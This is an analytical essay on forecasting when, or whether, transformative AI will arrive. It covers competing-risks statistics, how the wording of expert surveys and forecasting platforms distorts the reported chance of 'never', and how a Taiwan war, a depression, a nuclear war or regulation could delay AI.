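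A made-up case shows how assuming independence can make the estimate too low or too high. Suppose half of all possible histories involve an AI race, with annual hazards of 6% for TAI and 2% for catastrophe, and half are calm, with hazards of 2% and 0.5%. Within each half, the time when TAI would arrive is independent of the time when a catastrophe would occur. Without catastrophes, TAI would arrive within 30 years in 64% of histories. An analyst who sees only the pooled outcomes and assumes independence will calculate 62%, because catastrophes remove racing histories, where TAI was close, faster than calm ones. Swapping the two catastrophe hazards makes the histories with fast AI progress the safer ones. The true figure is still 64%, but the analyst will calculate 66%.

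An error of two points would matter little to most forecasts, but comparisons are more fragile. In *How dependent causes of death can make risk factors appear protective*, Slud and Byar (1988) gave an example of two groups in which assuming independence within each group puts the groups in the wrong order at every date, and they noted that statistics alone can never rule this out. Anyone who compares TAI's latent date under two policies by drawing two naive curves could, in principle, get the ranking backwards.

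Bans are the clearest case of dependence, because governments would be more inclined to ban advanced AI if it seemed close. In the engineers' example, a maintenance crew likewise replaces a part because it shows signs of wear, so the replacement date depends on when the part would have failed.

Lindqvist describes an assumption that makes such cases solvable. The part gives off a signal before it fails, and the crew notices the signal with a probability that does not depend on the part's age at failure. The failures the crew prevented would then have had the same distribution of ages as the failures it missed. Suppose TAI arrives by 2050 in 40% of histories, arrives later in another 40%, and is prevented by a ban in the remaining 20%. Half of all arrivals happen by 2050, so half of the prevented ones would have as well, and the latent probability of arrival by 2050 is 50%. The assumption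 fails if governments are better at noticing slow progress than sudden progress, which seems likely.

### Whether a latent date means anything

Some statisticians would do without latent times, because the hazards alone are enough to calculate every cumulative incidence. Andersen, Abildstrom and Rosthøj (2002), in *Competing risks as a multi-state model*, call independence between latent times "quite elusive" and say that the data cannot verify it. They find it interesting to ask what would happen if a cause of death disappeared, but say that data from a population exposed to all the causes cannot answer the question without further assumptions.

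A deeper objection is that there is no definite date when TAI would have arrived without a given cause until someone specifies how that cause is removed. Nuclear war, for example, might never happen because the great powers disarm, because one of them comes to dominate the rest, or because every crisis happens to end well. Disarmament might go along with less spending on military AI, and domination by one power might end the race or let the winner put all its resources into AI. Each of these worlds has its own date for TAI, and none of them is the actual world with only nuclear war removed.

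This objection is weak when the competing risk is an asteroid impact. A slightly different orbit would make the asteroid miss and change nothing else on Earth, so "TAI would have arrived in 2060" has a reasonably clear meaning. The impact date and the TAI date are also plausibly independent, since AI funding does not affect orbits. The latent date is somewhat less clear for a pandemic that starts by accident, and less clear still for an engineered one. Bans are the hardest case, because a world may have no ban because nobody there fears AI, perhaps due to slow progress.

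The case for keeping latent times is that people want to prevent catastrophes and need to know what would follow if they succeeded. Andersen and colleagues accept calculations of what would follow as a kind of sensitivity analysis, provided the analyst says which hazards change. Their example is to halve deaths from heart disease between the ages of 40 and 60, leave other death rates alone and recalculate life expectancy. Similarly, a forecaster can set the hazard of engineered pandemics to zero, leave the hazard of TAI unchanged and recalculate. This gives the naive curve with respect to pandemics, but with the assumption that TAI's hazard would not change stated explicitly.

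### Recovering the latent date with extra assumptions

Economists have tried to get around Tsiatis's theorem by using differences between individuals. Heckman and Honoré (1989) showed in *The identifiability of the competing risks model* that covariates (recorded features such as blood pressure) can make the latent times recoverable. Heckman and Taber outline the proof in *Econometric mixture models and more general models for unobservables in duration analysis*, for a model in which each covariate multiplies the two latent hazards by its own factors.

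The rates of the two events at the very start, before either has removed anyone, determine the factors. Comparing individuals with every combination of factors at one fixed time shows how the latent times depend on each other. The latent distribution of the first event can then be estimated from individuals whose hazard for the second is close to zero, because the second event almost never happens to them first.

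The proof requires the factors to range over all positive values and the dependence to be the same for everyone. Applying it to TAI would require observing many civilizations with known differences, some of them almost immune to catastrophe. Countries can't stand in for civilizations because TAI built in one country would soon spread to the others, and human extinction would affect all of them.

Statisticians disagree about whether data can test such assumptions. Shih, Lo and Wilke (2026) say in *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* that any restriction that narrows Peterson's bounds is untestable. Akhmedov (2026) gives a counterexample in *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates*, the assumption that one yes-or-no covariate affects only the first latent time and another affects only the second.

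For TAI, these might be whether chips are cheap and whether a treaty restricts work on pathogens, which gives four types of world. If the dependence also has a certain standard form, the four probabilities that nothing has happened by a given date must satisfy an equation, which real data could violate. A violation would show that at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which one.

The other approach is to assume a specific form of dependence. A copula is a function that joins two probability distributions into a joint one, and it fully describes how the two variables depend on each other. Zheng and Klein (1996) showed in *Identifiability and Estimation of Marginal Survival Functions for Dependent Competing Risks* that if the copula is known, the observable probabilities determine both latent distributions. Independence is the special case in which the copula multiplies the two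 probabilities.

The table below applies this to the forecast of 60% for TAI and 10% for catastrophe by 2050. The calculation keeps the observed hazards in constant proportion and models the dependence between the two dates with a Clayton copula, a common one-parameter family. Kendall's tau, which measures this dependence, is 1 if histories with earlier TAI dates always have earlier catastrophe dates, −1 if they always have later ones, and 0 if the two dates are independent.

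| Kendall's tau | Latent probability of TAI by 2050 |
|---|---|
| −1 | 60.0% |
| −1/3 | 62.5% |
| 0 | 64.4% |
| 1/3 | 66.7% |
| 1 | 70.0% |

The observable forecast is the same in every row, so the choice of row depends entirely on the forecaster's beliefs about the world. A forecaster who thinks racing matters more than prosperity, but doesn't know by how much, can still rule out the top two rows and report a range of 64% to 70%.

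### What a "no catastrophe" date has to come with

A forecaster who says "TAI by 2050, if there is no catastrophe" has to specify which events count as catastrophes, since assuming no pandemic is different from assuming no worldwide ban. The forecaster also has to specify how those events are avoided, and whether that would change the pace of AI research. Survey questions with a disruption clause usually leave both points unspecified.

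Next, the forecaster can specify the dependence between TAI and the catastrophe by assuming independence, naming a copula, or stating how close TAI was, on average, in the histories that the catastrophe cut short. Without such an assumption, the observable probabilities support only a range between Peterson's bounds, which is 60% to 70% in the running example.

A forecaster could make a usable statement such as "If laboratories prevent engineered pandemics by screening orders for dangerous DNA, and AI investment continues as it would have anyway, TAI has a 67% chance of arriving by 2050, because I think pandemics are most likely in the worlds where AI is moving fastest." People can dispute each part of this statement. The forecaster can also avoid estimating latent dates and give the hazards of TAI and of each competing event in the world as it is, which is enough to calculate the chance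 that TAI is never built.

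## How question wording changes the reported chance of never

Researchers seldom ask directly for the chance that nobody will ever build TAI. They ask for dates instead, and the best-known surveys ask respondents to assume no major disruption, so people who worry about pandemics and wars have to leave those risks out of their answers. The same person can therefore report a sizeable chance of "never" in one survey and almost none in another. The reported chance also depends on the milestone, on whether respondents can answer "never", and on how analysts treat that answer.

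### Three questionnaires and two clauses

In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, polled the participants of its conference on machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 replies. The date question began "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress" and asked by which years respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks. A second sentence invited anyone who thought this would never happen to answer "never".

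Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They wanted answers they could compare with earlier ones, but they changed the condition, asking respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never".

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys that used the same wording with 738 AI researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Half of the respondents entered the number of years until the chance of HLMI reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and those who thought it would never reach one of those levels had to write "never" or "infinity" instead of a number. The other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years and had no place to write "never".

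The change of condition after 2011 may have affected whether respondents counted a worldwide ban on advanced AI as one way for the milestone never to arrive. Respondents in 2011 should have counted it, because such a ban is not a global catastrophe. Read literally, the later wording does not exclude a ban on advanced AI alone either, just as such a ban would not breach the proviso of Bostrom's completion conjecture. But many people would take the later wording as an instruction to imagine that nothing goes badly wrong for AI research. It is also unclear whether respondents excluded an AI winter, since nobody asked them which events they had set aside.

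Grace and colleagues also told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. If laboratories could build HLMI but governments forbade its use, HLMI would count as having arrived, but TAI would not. The definition therefore excludes one way TAI might never arrive, in addition to any that the clause excludes.

### What people mean when they tick "never"

The most sceptical result on record comes from a multiple-choice question that had no disruption clause. Researchers answered it in 2006 at Dartmouth College, fifty years after the meeting there that gave AI its name. The organisers never published the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them. Of the 123 people who answered the question of when machines would be able to simulate "every other aspect of human intelligence", 50 (41%) chose "never", another 50 chose "more than 50 years", and 23 chose something sooner.

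The 41% is the share of participants who chose "never", not a probability. Each participant picked one of five answers, so "never" was the natural choice for someone who was certain of it, but also for someone who thought it 35% likely and each other answer less likely. The share choosing "never" also depended heavily on the milestone. On the same day, participants were asked when people would understand the brain well enough to build machines that simulate human thought. "Never" got 21% of the votes when the question was about the brain's basic operations and 14% when it was about its architecture. The number of voters differed between questions, but some participants evidently expected machines that would simulate human thought but not every aspect of intelligence.

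In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2 of the 170 respondents (1.2%) ticked "never" at the 10% mark, 7 (4.1%) at the 50% mark and 28 (16.5%) at the 90% mark. The form asked for the year by which HLMI would be 90% likely to exist, and there is no such year for anyone who gives "never" at least a 10% chance, so the 16.5% is not the share of experts who thought HLMI impossible. A respondent who thought HLMI 85% likely to arrive eventually, and probably by 2040, would have had to tick "never" at the 90% mark. The two respondents who ticked "never" even at the 10% mark came closest to calling HLMI impossible.

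We can also use the ticks to bound each respondent's doubt, if we assume that anyone who ticked "never" at one mark also ticked it at the higher marks.

| Lowest mark at which "never" was ticked | Respondents | Chance they gave to "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | at least 90% |
| 50% | 5 | 50% to 90% |
| 90% | 21 | 10% to 50% |
| None | 142 | at most 10% |

If we assign each respondent the lowest chance of "never" consistent with their ticks, the average is about 4%. If we assign the highest, it is about 18%. Nearly half of the 18% comes from the 142 people who ticked nothing, because the form could not record a chance smaller than 10%.

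Sandberg and Bostrom got a similar result. Two of their 35 respondents implied that human-level machine intelligence was impossible, and three more put its eventual probability between 50% and 90%. The same calculation gives an average chance of "never" between 7% and 19%. They called their poll informal and advised taking it "with a large grain of salt", so the agreement may be partly luck.

When a question includes a disruption clause, any doubt that HLMI will be built should reflect the chance that it is impossible or too difficult for any amount of effort, or a case the clause leaves unclear, such as a ban. Suppose a respondent is sure that HLMI is possible but thinks there is a 15% chance that humanity will die out first. That person should name a year at all three probability marks under the clause, but would have to answer "never" at the 90% mark without it.

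Respondents may not have been so careful. An earlier question in the same survey listed research approaches that might contribute to HLMI, and 17.8%, about 30 people, selected "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Anyone who believed that should have ticked "never" at every mark, yet only seven people did so even at the 50% mark. Most of the 30 must have either named a year for HLMI or left the question blank. Some may have meant that no single method would be enough. Either way, the "never" ticks are a rough measure of what these experts believed.

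Comparing the two meetings tells us little about the clause. The nearest counterpart to the 41% at Dartmouth is the 4.1% in the later survey who ticked "never" at the 50% mark, since both groups contain people who found "never" the most plausible outcome. The clause could explain this tenfold difference only if most of the 50 sceptics at Dartmouth were thinking of extinction or collapse when they answered a question about what machines would be able to do, which is hard to believe. The later survey also had a different audience and asked about a much easier milestone, doing most human professions as well as a typical person.

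Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. This made almost no difference to the date for a 50% chance of HLMI, because only seven experts answered "never". For a 90% chance, 28 did. If those answers had counted as infinitely late dates, the median of all 170 answers would have been roughly the 60th percentile of the dates that people named. The reported median of 2075 for a 90% chance therefore describes only the experts who named a date.

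### One group of forecasters, with and without the condition

A better test would put both kinds of question to the same people. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records on shorter-term questions, came close to this in 2022. Eleven members gave an aggregate 81% chance of TAI by 2100 "barring pre-TAI catastrophe". For another client, the FTX Foundation, they gave 73% for AGI by 2100 without that condition. The unconditional figure is lower, as it should be. If TAI and AGI were the same milestone, the two figures would imply roughly a 10% chance that a catastrophe comes first.

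The milestones differed. The foundation defined AGI by its effects, as AI that transforms the world about as profoundly as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour would. This may well be a more demanding milestone than an industrial revolution, in which case an unknown share of the eight points comes from the definition.

Individual forecasts ran from 45% to 99.5% when the question assumed no catastrophe, and from 45% to 80% when it didn't. If the same eleven people answered both questions, the forecaster who gave TAI 99.5% barring a catastrophe gave AGI at most 80% without that condition, a drop of at least 19 points for catastrophe and definition together. The aggregates don't show this drop because Samotsvety removed the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging the odds.

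In January 2023, eight of the forecasters gave new dates for AGI, and Samotsvety published each person's dates. AGI now meant a system that could pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try in good faith to identify it as a machine. The question had no disruption clause, although the forecasters considered particular disruptions, such as a conflict over Taiwan. On average, they gave AGI an 81% chance of arriving by 2100.

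Six of the eight named a year by which AGI would be 90% likely, with answers ranging from 2075 to 2250. The other two could not, because they put the chance that AGI ever arrives between 80% and 90%. One cited unrecoverable catastrophes, and the other cited existential risks other than misaligned AI. Neither cited the possibility that AGI can't be built. Few other published forecasts include reasons for "never" alongside the number.

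These two also gave the highest chances of AGI by 2030, 39% and 40%, and the earliest median dates, 2034 and 2035. The rest gave between 20% and 35% by 2030. A shorter wait would normally leave less chance for something else to come first, but one of the two noted that existential risk rises as people use more advanced AI, for example in nuclear command and control.

These forecasters' doubt that AGI will ever arrive is hard to see in their forecasts for particular dates. The forecaster who gave a 39% chance of AGI by 2030 gave 75% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, so the probability barely rises after 2050. This implies that if AGI has not arrived by 2100, it probably never will.

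Samotsvety gives 2164 as the mean year by which AGI is 90% likely, but that mean covers only the six forecasters who named a year. It leaves out the two who didn't, just as the averages in the expert survey ten years earlier left out people who ticked "never". Across all eight forecasters, the average chance that AGI never arrives must lie between 2.5% and 12.5%. This range shows what careful forecasters believed in early 2023, but it is weak evidence about the actual chance, because the group is small and its record comes mostly from questions that resolve within twelve months.

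### The 69-year gap between two similar milestones

The disruption clause appears to have a much larger effect in the surveys of AI researchers. In the October 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but gave "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, a 50% chance only by 2116. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the two dates ought to be close. Only the HLMI question included the disruption clause.

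Expected disruptions are very unlikely to account for the whole 69-year gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance within about four years and full automation a 10% chance within about fourteen. If the two were the same event, with a constant hazard, and the questions differed only in the clause about disruption, events that prevent full automation would need a hazard of about 23% a year. Hardly anyone thinks civilization's prospects for the next decade are that poor.

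Changes in the gap over time also count against the clause as the explanation. The gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023, and Grace and colleagues report that only the HLMI question included the clause. If the clause had caused the gap, researchers' fear of disruption would have had to rise steeply and then fall sharply within little more than a year.

The order of the questions is a more likely cause. Before respondents gave a date for full automation, they predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the job hardest to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has read an abstract phrase about "every task". Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap, and they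 list the clause as one of several differences.

Sarma and colleagues describe the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That would be a natural explanation, but respondents were given the same instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption, in this question. Some may have ignored that instruction.

One effect of wording is better established because Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of two question formats, with the same clause and the same definition in both. Respondents who named years for fixed probabilities put the 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who named probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. A difference of a few decades between two differently worded questions could therefore come from the wording alone, without any effect from the risk of catastrophe.

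### Curves that have to end at 100%

The published curves from these surveys cannot show a chance of "never", whatever the respondents believed. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each set of three and then averaged the fitted curves. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ, and the probability that the event has happened by time t is

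F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx.

As t grows without limit, the integral approaches Γ(k), so F(t) approaches 1 for every choice of k and θ. Every fitted curve, and therefore their average, gives a probability of 1 that HLMI eventually arrives.

Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI never arrives. She gives it a 40% chance of arriving within 10 years, 57% within 20 and 68% within 40, after which her probability barely rises and never passes 70%. A gamma curve with a shape of 0.5 and a scale of 68 years gives 41%, 56% and 72% at those dates, within five points of each of her answers. But the gamma curve keeps rising, to 91% after 100 years and 98% after 200. An analyst who fits this curve to her answers will report that she thinks HLMI is certain to arrive, but slowly.

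To allow for "never", the analyst can multiply F(t) by a third number, π, the probability that the event ever happens, but respondents would have to give π themselves. Estimating it with the other two numbers would not work well in practice. In the example, a curve that levels off at 70% and one that slowly approaches 100% are nearly the same for the first 40 years, so three answers about the next few decades can't separate "never" from "very late".

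Some respondents in 2023 wrote "never" or "infinity", which Grace and colleagues replaced with 100,000,000 years. They report that their analysis was insensitive to the size of this number. In the 2022 survey, they had instead used the latest year that any other respondent gave. If someone answers 10 years, 30 years and "never" for the three probabilities, the third answer becomes a 90% chance of HLMI within 100 million years. Any gamma curve that roughly fits the first two answers reaches 100% long before then, so it misses the third by ten points. A least-squares fit would therefore follow the first two answers, and the "never" would have almost no effect on it.

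This has little effect on the survey's main results, which are dates in the next few decades. But the curves' approach to 100% is not evidence that AI researchers expect HLMI to come eventually. Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised data, so someone could count how many respondents wrote "never", and at which marks, and compare the result with the figures from 2012 and 2013.

### Dates that never come

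Metaculus lets anyone predict the date of an event and scores the predictions later. In October 2026 its median date for the first general AI system was November 2030, with half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. Fourteen months earlier the median had been July 2032. For a "weakly general" system, which has easier criteria, the October 2026 median was September 2027. These dates are far earlier than the 2047 from the survey of AI researchers, but both milestones are easier than HLMI.

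A question that asks for a date needs an end point so that it can be settled. Metaculus opened *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) with a range that ends at 2199. In August 2025, forecasters collectively put 1.4% of their probability after that year. This 1.4% includes late arrival as well as no arrival ever, so on its face it is a ceiling on the chance of "never". Some of the forecasters discussed above put the chance of "never" at seven times that figure or more.

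Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* advise authors to leave a range open if there is even a small chance that the answer falls outside it. For an event that may never happen, the author chooses the period of interest and the question resolves at its end. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, if the date falls beyond the upper bound, the platform scores the question as a yes-or-no one, using the total probability that the forecaster placed beyond the bound. It doesn't collect how that probability is divided among later dates. If the range ended before 2210, somebody who expected general AI in 2210 and somebody who thought it impossible would get the same score.

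The same thing happens with smaller matters, such as when George R. R. Martin's novel *The Winds of Winter* would come out. *FOReCAst*, a dataset of forecasting questions, includes that question and records the answer, from December 2021, as "above_upper_bound". The book had not appeared, and the entry would be the same if Martin had abandoned it.

Scoring creates a further problem when "never" means extinction. If humanity dies out before anyone builds general AI, no one will be left to resolve the question or earn points. A forecaster who wants a good score therefore has no reason to assign any probability to that outcome and can spread it over the years when someone might still be keeping score. This has the same effect as telling forecasters to assume no disruption, but only for extinction and the worst collapses. A lasting ban would leave the scorekeepers alive, so forecasters who expected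 one would have good reason to put probability beyond 2199.

The aggregate may also understate doubt. Metaculus describes its community prediction as a time-weighted median of all forecasters. If 60 out of 100 forecasters gave 1% to dates beyond 2199 and the other 40 gave 20%, the median would be 1% and the average 8.6%. Because a minority often holds most of the doubt, the choice between a median and an average can affect the reported chance of "never" more than the question's wording does.

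Metaculus' *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence* (2024) comes closer to the competing-risks view because it also requires that no major global conflict has occurred. In November 2025, 99 forecasters gave this a 5% chance. In competing-risks terms, that is the probability of event-free survival to 2050, if a major war counts as the competing event. The other 95% covers every outcome with AGI, a war or both, without distinguishing which came first. A war might also delay AGI without stopping it.

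The 5% is still informative when compared with the answers to the date question. In August 2025, forecasters gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2041, which leaves at most a 25% chance, and probably less, of no AGI by 2050. Suppose that chance is 20%. If the 99 forecasters who gave the 5% shared the beliefs of the roughly 1,700 who answered the date question, and meant the same thing by AGI, then 15 of those 20 percentage points would have to come from futures with a major war. Either forecasters think that a world without AGI in 2050 will most likely have fought a major war, or the two groups disagree. Disagreement is quite possible, since one group had only 99 people.

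### Newer surveys, and an experiment that nobody has run

Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, still treated the October 2023 survey as the latest large survey of AI experts, though smaller and more frequent surveys have provided some newer forecasts. In the forecasting survey described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants gave a median date of 2030 for HLMI, which they took to mean AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. These participants chose to take part, and the organisers call their timelines "fairly aggressive".

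The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, which included questions about AGI timelines and the factors that would enable or block AGI. Asking what could block AGI is better than asking only for a date, because respondents have to name an obstacle. But something that blocks AGI up to a given year may only postpone it, so researchers also need to ask whether the obstacle would last.

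No published survey seems to have randomised the disruption clause itself. Grace and colleagues already gave different versions of their questions to random subsets of respondents, and a researcher could easily do the same with the clause, keeping the milestone, the preceding questions and the answer format fixed. The difference between the two groups' answers would measure how much risk respondents think the clause removes.

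The experiment would have to ask for more than a median date, because the clause should move the median by a year or so at most where people expect HLMI within a decade or two. The effect should be largest in answers to "What is the probability that this ever happens?" Surveys have so far collected that probability only indirectly, by letting respondents tick "never" at three probability levels.

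Estimates of small probabilities can also depend on the examples a survey includes. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were far lower when the graduates first saw example odds for unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may give steadier estimates, but a survey with "1 in 10,000" as an example could still get a very different chance of "never" from one with a list starting at 5%. Researchers who test the clause should randomise the examples too.

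## Events that would delay AI by decades without preventing it

Most things that might block transformative AI in a given decade, such as a war, an economic slump or a new law, eventually end, and people can then resume the work. The delay doesn't itself prevent transformative AI, but it slightly raises the probability that it is never built, because the extra years allow more time for events that could prevent it permanently.

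### What a delay adds to the never share

Suppose events that would permanently prevent TAI have a constant hazard of c per year. If TAI would otherwise arrive after T years, the chance that no such event comes first is exp(−cT). A delay of D years multiplies this chance by exp(−cD). This factor doesn't depend on T, so a given delay reduces the chance by the same fraction whether TAI was five years away or fifty. When cD is small, that fraction is about cD.

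If events that would permanently prevent TAI have a hazard of 0.2% a year, a 30-year delay adds about 6 percentage points to the probability that TAI is never built, for someone otherwise sure it would come. It adds less for someone who already had doubts. In the earlier case with a TAI hazard of 2%, the delay raises the chance that a permanent event comes first from 9% to 14%. The table shows the fraction of the probability of TAI that a delay removes.

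| Delay | c = 0.1% a year | c = 0.2% a year | c = 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 10 years | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 30 years | 3.0% | 5.8% | 25.9% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 18.1% | 63.2% |

These figures assume the delay is certain. If its probability is one in three, it adds a third as much, so a ten-year delay adds about 0.7 percentage points at 0.2% a year. Few forecasters know c well enough for a difference that small to matter.

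D is the delay in TAI's arrival, which can differ from the length of the interruption. If progress stops for five years and then resumes at its old speed, every forecast moves back five years. If progress instead runs at half speed from now on, the remaining wait doubles, which adds five years to a five-year forecast and fifty to a fifty-year forecast. The hazard c can also change during the delay, since a war that stops chip plants may also make nuclear war more likely.

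### A war over Taiwan

Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's high-end chips, according to Mickle's *New York Times* investigation *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* (February 2026). Most come from one firm, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains, puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its fast memory to make a working AI chip, at roughly 90%.

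An invader of Taiwan probably could not keep TSMC's chip plants running. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, quote TSMC's chairman at the time, who said that taking the plants by force would leave them "not operable", because they rely on constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, spare parts and software. They add that Taiwanese staff, the Taiwanese government or the Americans might sabotage the plants. Even after a bloodless takeover, sanctions would probably cut off trade.

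AI research would continue at first. Many large American technology companies hold enough chips to operate for several months, according to a confidential 2022 industry report that Mickle describes, and the chips already in data centres would keep working. But AI chips typically last only a few years, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out. Without new supply, the world's computing power for AI would stop growing and then shrink.

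The best evidence on how long the gap would last comes from Arizona. TSMC committed to a second plant there around 2022, and Zhang (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a report on the company's October 2026 earnings call, says that volume production will begin in the third quarter of 2027. That is about five years in peacetime for an experienced builder that had already announced its first plant next door. In a war, everyone would want new plants at once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect Samsung, Intel and TSMC's foreign plants to take over only after years, because rival plants have no idle capacity and engineers have to rework each chip design for a different production process.

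The world's dependence on Taiwan is falling slowly, if at all. The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term. In February 2026, Taiwan called moving 40% of its capacity "impossible", according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. TSMC plans 13 more advanced plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. Mickle adds that the AI chips TSMC had begun making in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

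Five to ten years seems a fair guess for the delay from losing Taiwan's chips. At 0.2% a year, that would add one to two percentage points to the chance that transformative AI is never built. The Casimir Pulaski Foundation's *180 kilometers that shape the global economy* likewise refers to "years of technological stagnation", not decades. China might also continue developing AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion would harm Western AI much more than Chinese AI, and Chinese regulators are considering whether to bar their own companies from using foreign chip plants, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. But the 2022 industry report estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut China's output by 16% and America's by 11%, and a shrinking economy has less to spend on data centres.

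*Superintelligence Strategy* says that many analysts put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan within a decade in double digits. In January 2023, Samotsvety's forecasters gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030. They estimated that AGI by then would be roughly 20% more likely without trouble between China and Taiwan, though they called this "highly uncertain". If they meant a relative increase, the chance without trouble was about 37%. That implies they gave trouble at least a one-in-six chance, which is enough only if trouble would rule out AGI by 2030. If trouble would only halve the chance of AGI by then, they must have given trouble a one-in-three chance.

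### A depression or an investment crash

A depression leaves the chip plants standing but cuts off funding. The usual precedent is the Great Depression. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that inventors kept inventing through the 1930s, but that American patent applications fell by over 40% and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. Patents are a rough measure of progress, and a world war came in between, so the thirty-year gap is more of an upper limit on the delay than an estimate of it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count one such slump in about 200 years of American history, which gives a 10% chance in any 20 years, and assume that half of such slumps would delay AGI past 2043.

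AI has its own investment cycle on top of the general economic one. TSMC expects to spend a record $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, and forecasts from analysts Zhang cites average about $75 billion for 2027. That spending makes sense only if AI companies keep ordering chips. If their revenues disappointed investors, chip orders would fall, and construction of new plants would slow soon after.

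A short crash might do little harm, though. TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way, which could make chips for any customer once finished. Computing power would become cheap for the laboratories that survived. A crash would do damage if it went on longer than the few years an AI chip lasts, because the installed chips would wear out with nothing to replace them.

The worst case combines a war with an economic slump. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites one estimate that losing Taiwan's chips would push America into an "immediate Great Depression", and another that a conflict would cut world output by a tenth in a single year. A forecaster who lists war and depression as separate risks could count the same slump twice.

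### A limited nuclear war

Some nuclear wars would leave most of the world's population and industry intact and still badly slow AI development, because it depends on a few places. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that AI researchers cluster in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and that losing thousands of them would plausibly set the field back by years. Some essential equipment also comes from a single firm. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

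There is no precedent for how long recovery from a nuclear war would take. Rebuilding several parts of the chip supply chain at once would take longer than replacing TSMC alone, and a frightened or bankrupt government might have other priorities for a generation. Of the setbacks in this section, nuclear war seems the most likely to delay AI by decades. It is also the most likely to raise the annual risk that AI is permanently prevented, since a world that has just used nuclear weapons may use them again. A 30-year delay lowers the chance that transformative AI is ever built by 6 percentage points if that risk is 0.2% a year, and by 11 points if it is 0.4%.

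These probability estimates are weak. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 10% chance of a nuclear war between great powers by 2043 and a 70% chance that such a war would delay AGI beyond that year, which gives a 7% chance of both. They cite a 2022 tournament in which forecasters gave a 2% chance that a nuclear war would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, but a war could wreck the chip industry with far fewer deaths. The short-term forecasts they collected in autumn 2022, during the war in Ukraine, ranged from 1.6% to 17% for various kinds of nuclear escalation, which suggests that the forecasters had little evidence.

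### Regulation in one country

Governments have halted some technologies for a few years and others for decades. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list consumer genetic tests, which American regulators held back from 2013 to 2017, along with human cloning since the 1990s and nuclear power since the 1970s, although many countries kept building reactors.

A law that stopped AI development in one country would delay transformative AI only until another country's laboratories caught up. The Council on Foreign Relations reported in September 2026 that most observers measure America's lead over China in months, so if American laboratories had to stop, Chinese ones might reach the same point within a year. But American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If Chinese laboratories depend on this, they might slow down without new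 American models to copy. A reasonable guess is a delay of a few years. A delay of decades would require a ban that bound every leading country at once, and whether such a ban could last indefinitely is a separate question.

Government friction short of a ban has had little effect so far. In 2025 the forecasting company FutureSearch expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to delay superhuman coders, AI systems that can do any coding task as well as a leading laboratory's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic, a leading AI laboratory, a supply-chain risk, and a judge blocked the order. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) calls the friction "very real" but moves the expected arrival of superhuman coders a year earlier, from 2032 to 2031.

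### A technical plateau

The two best-known AI winters ran from the mid-1970s to about 1980 and from the late 1980s into the 1990s. In both, funders left after results fell short of what researchers had promised, and funding returned within about a decade, once somebody had a method that worked better. These are only two cases, from a time when AI was a small academic field.

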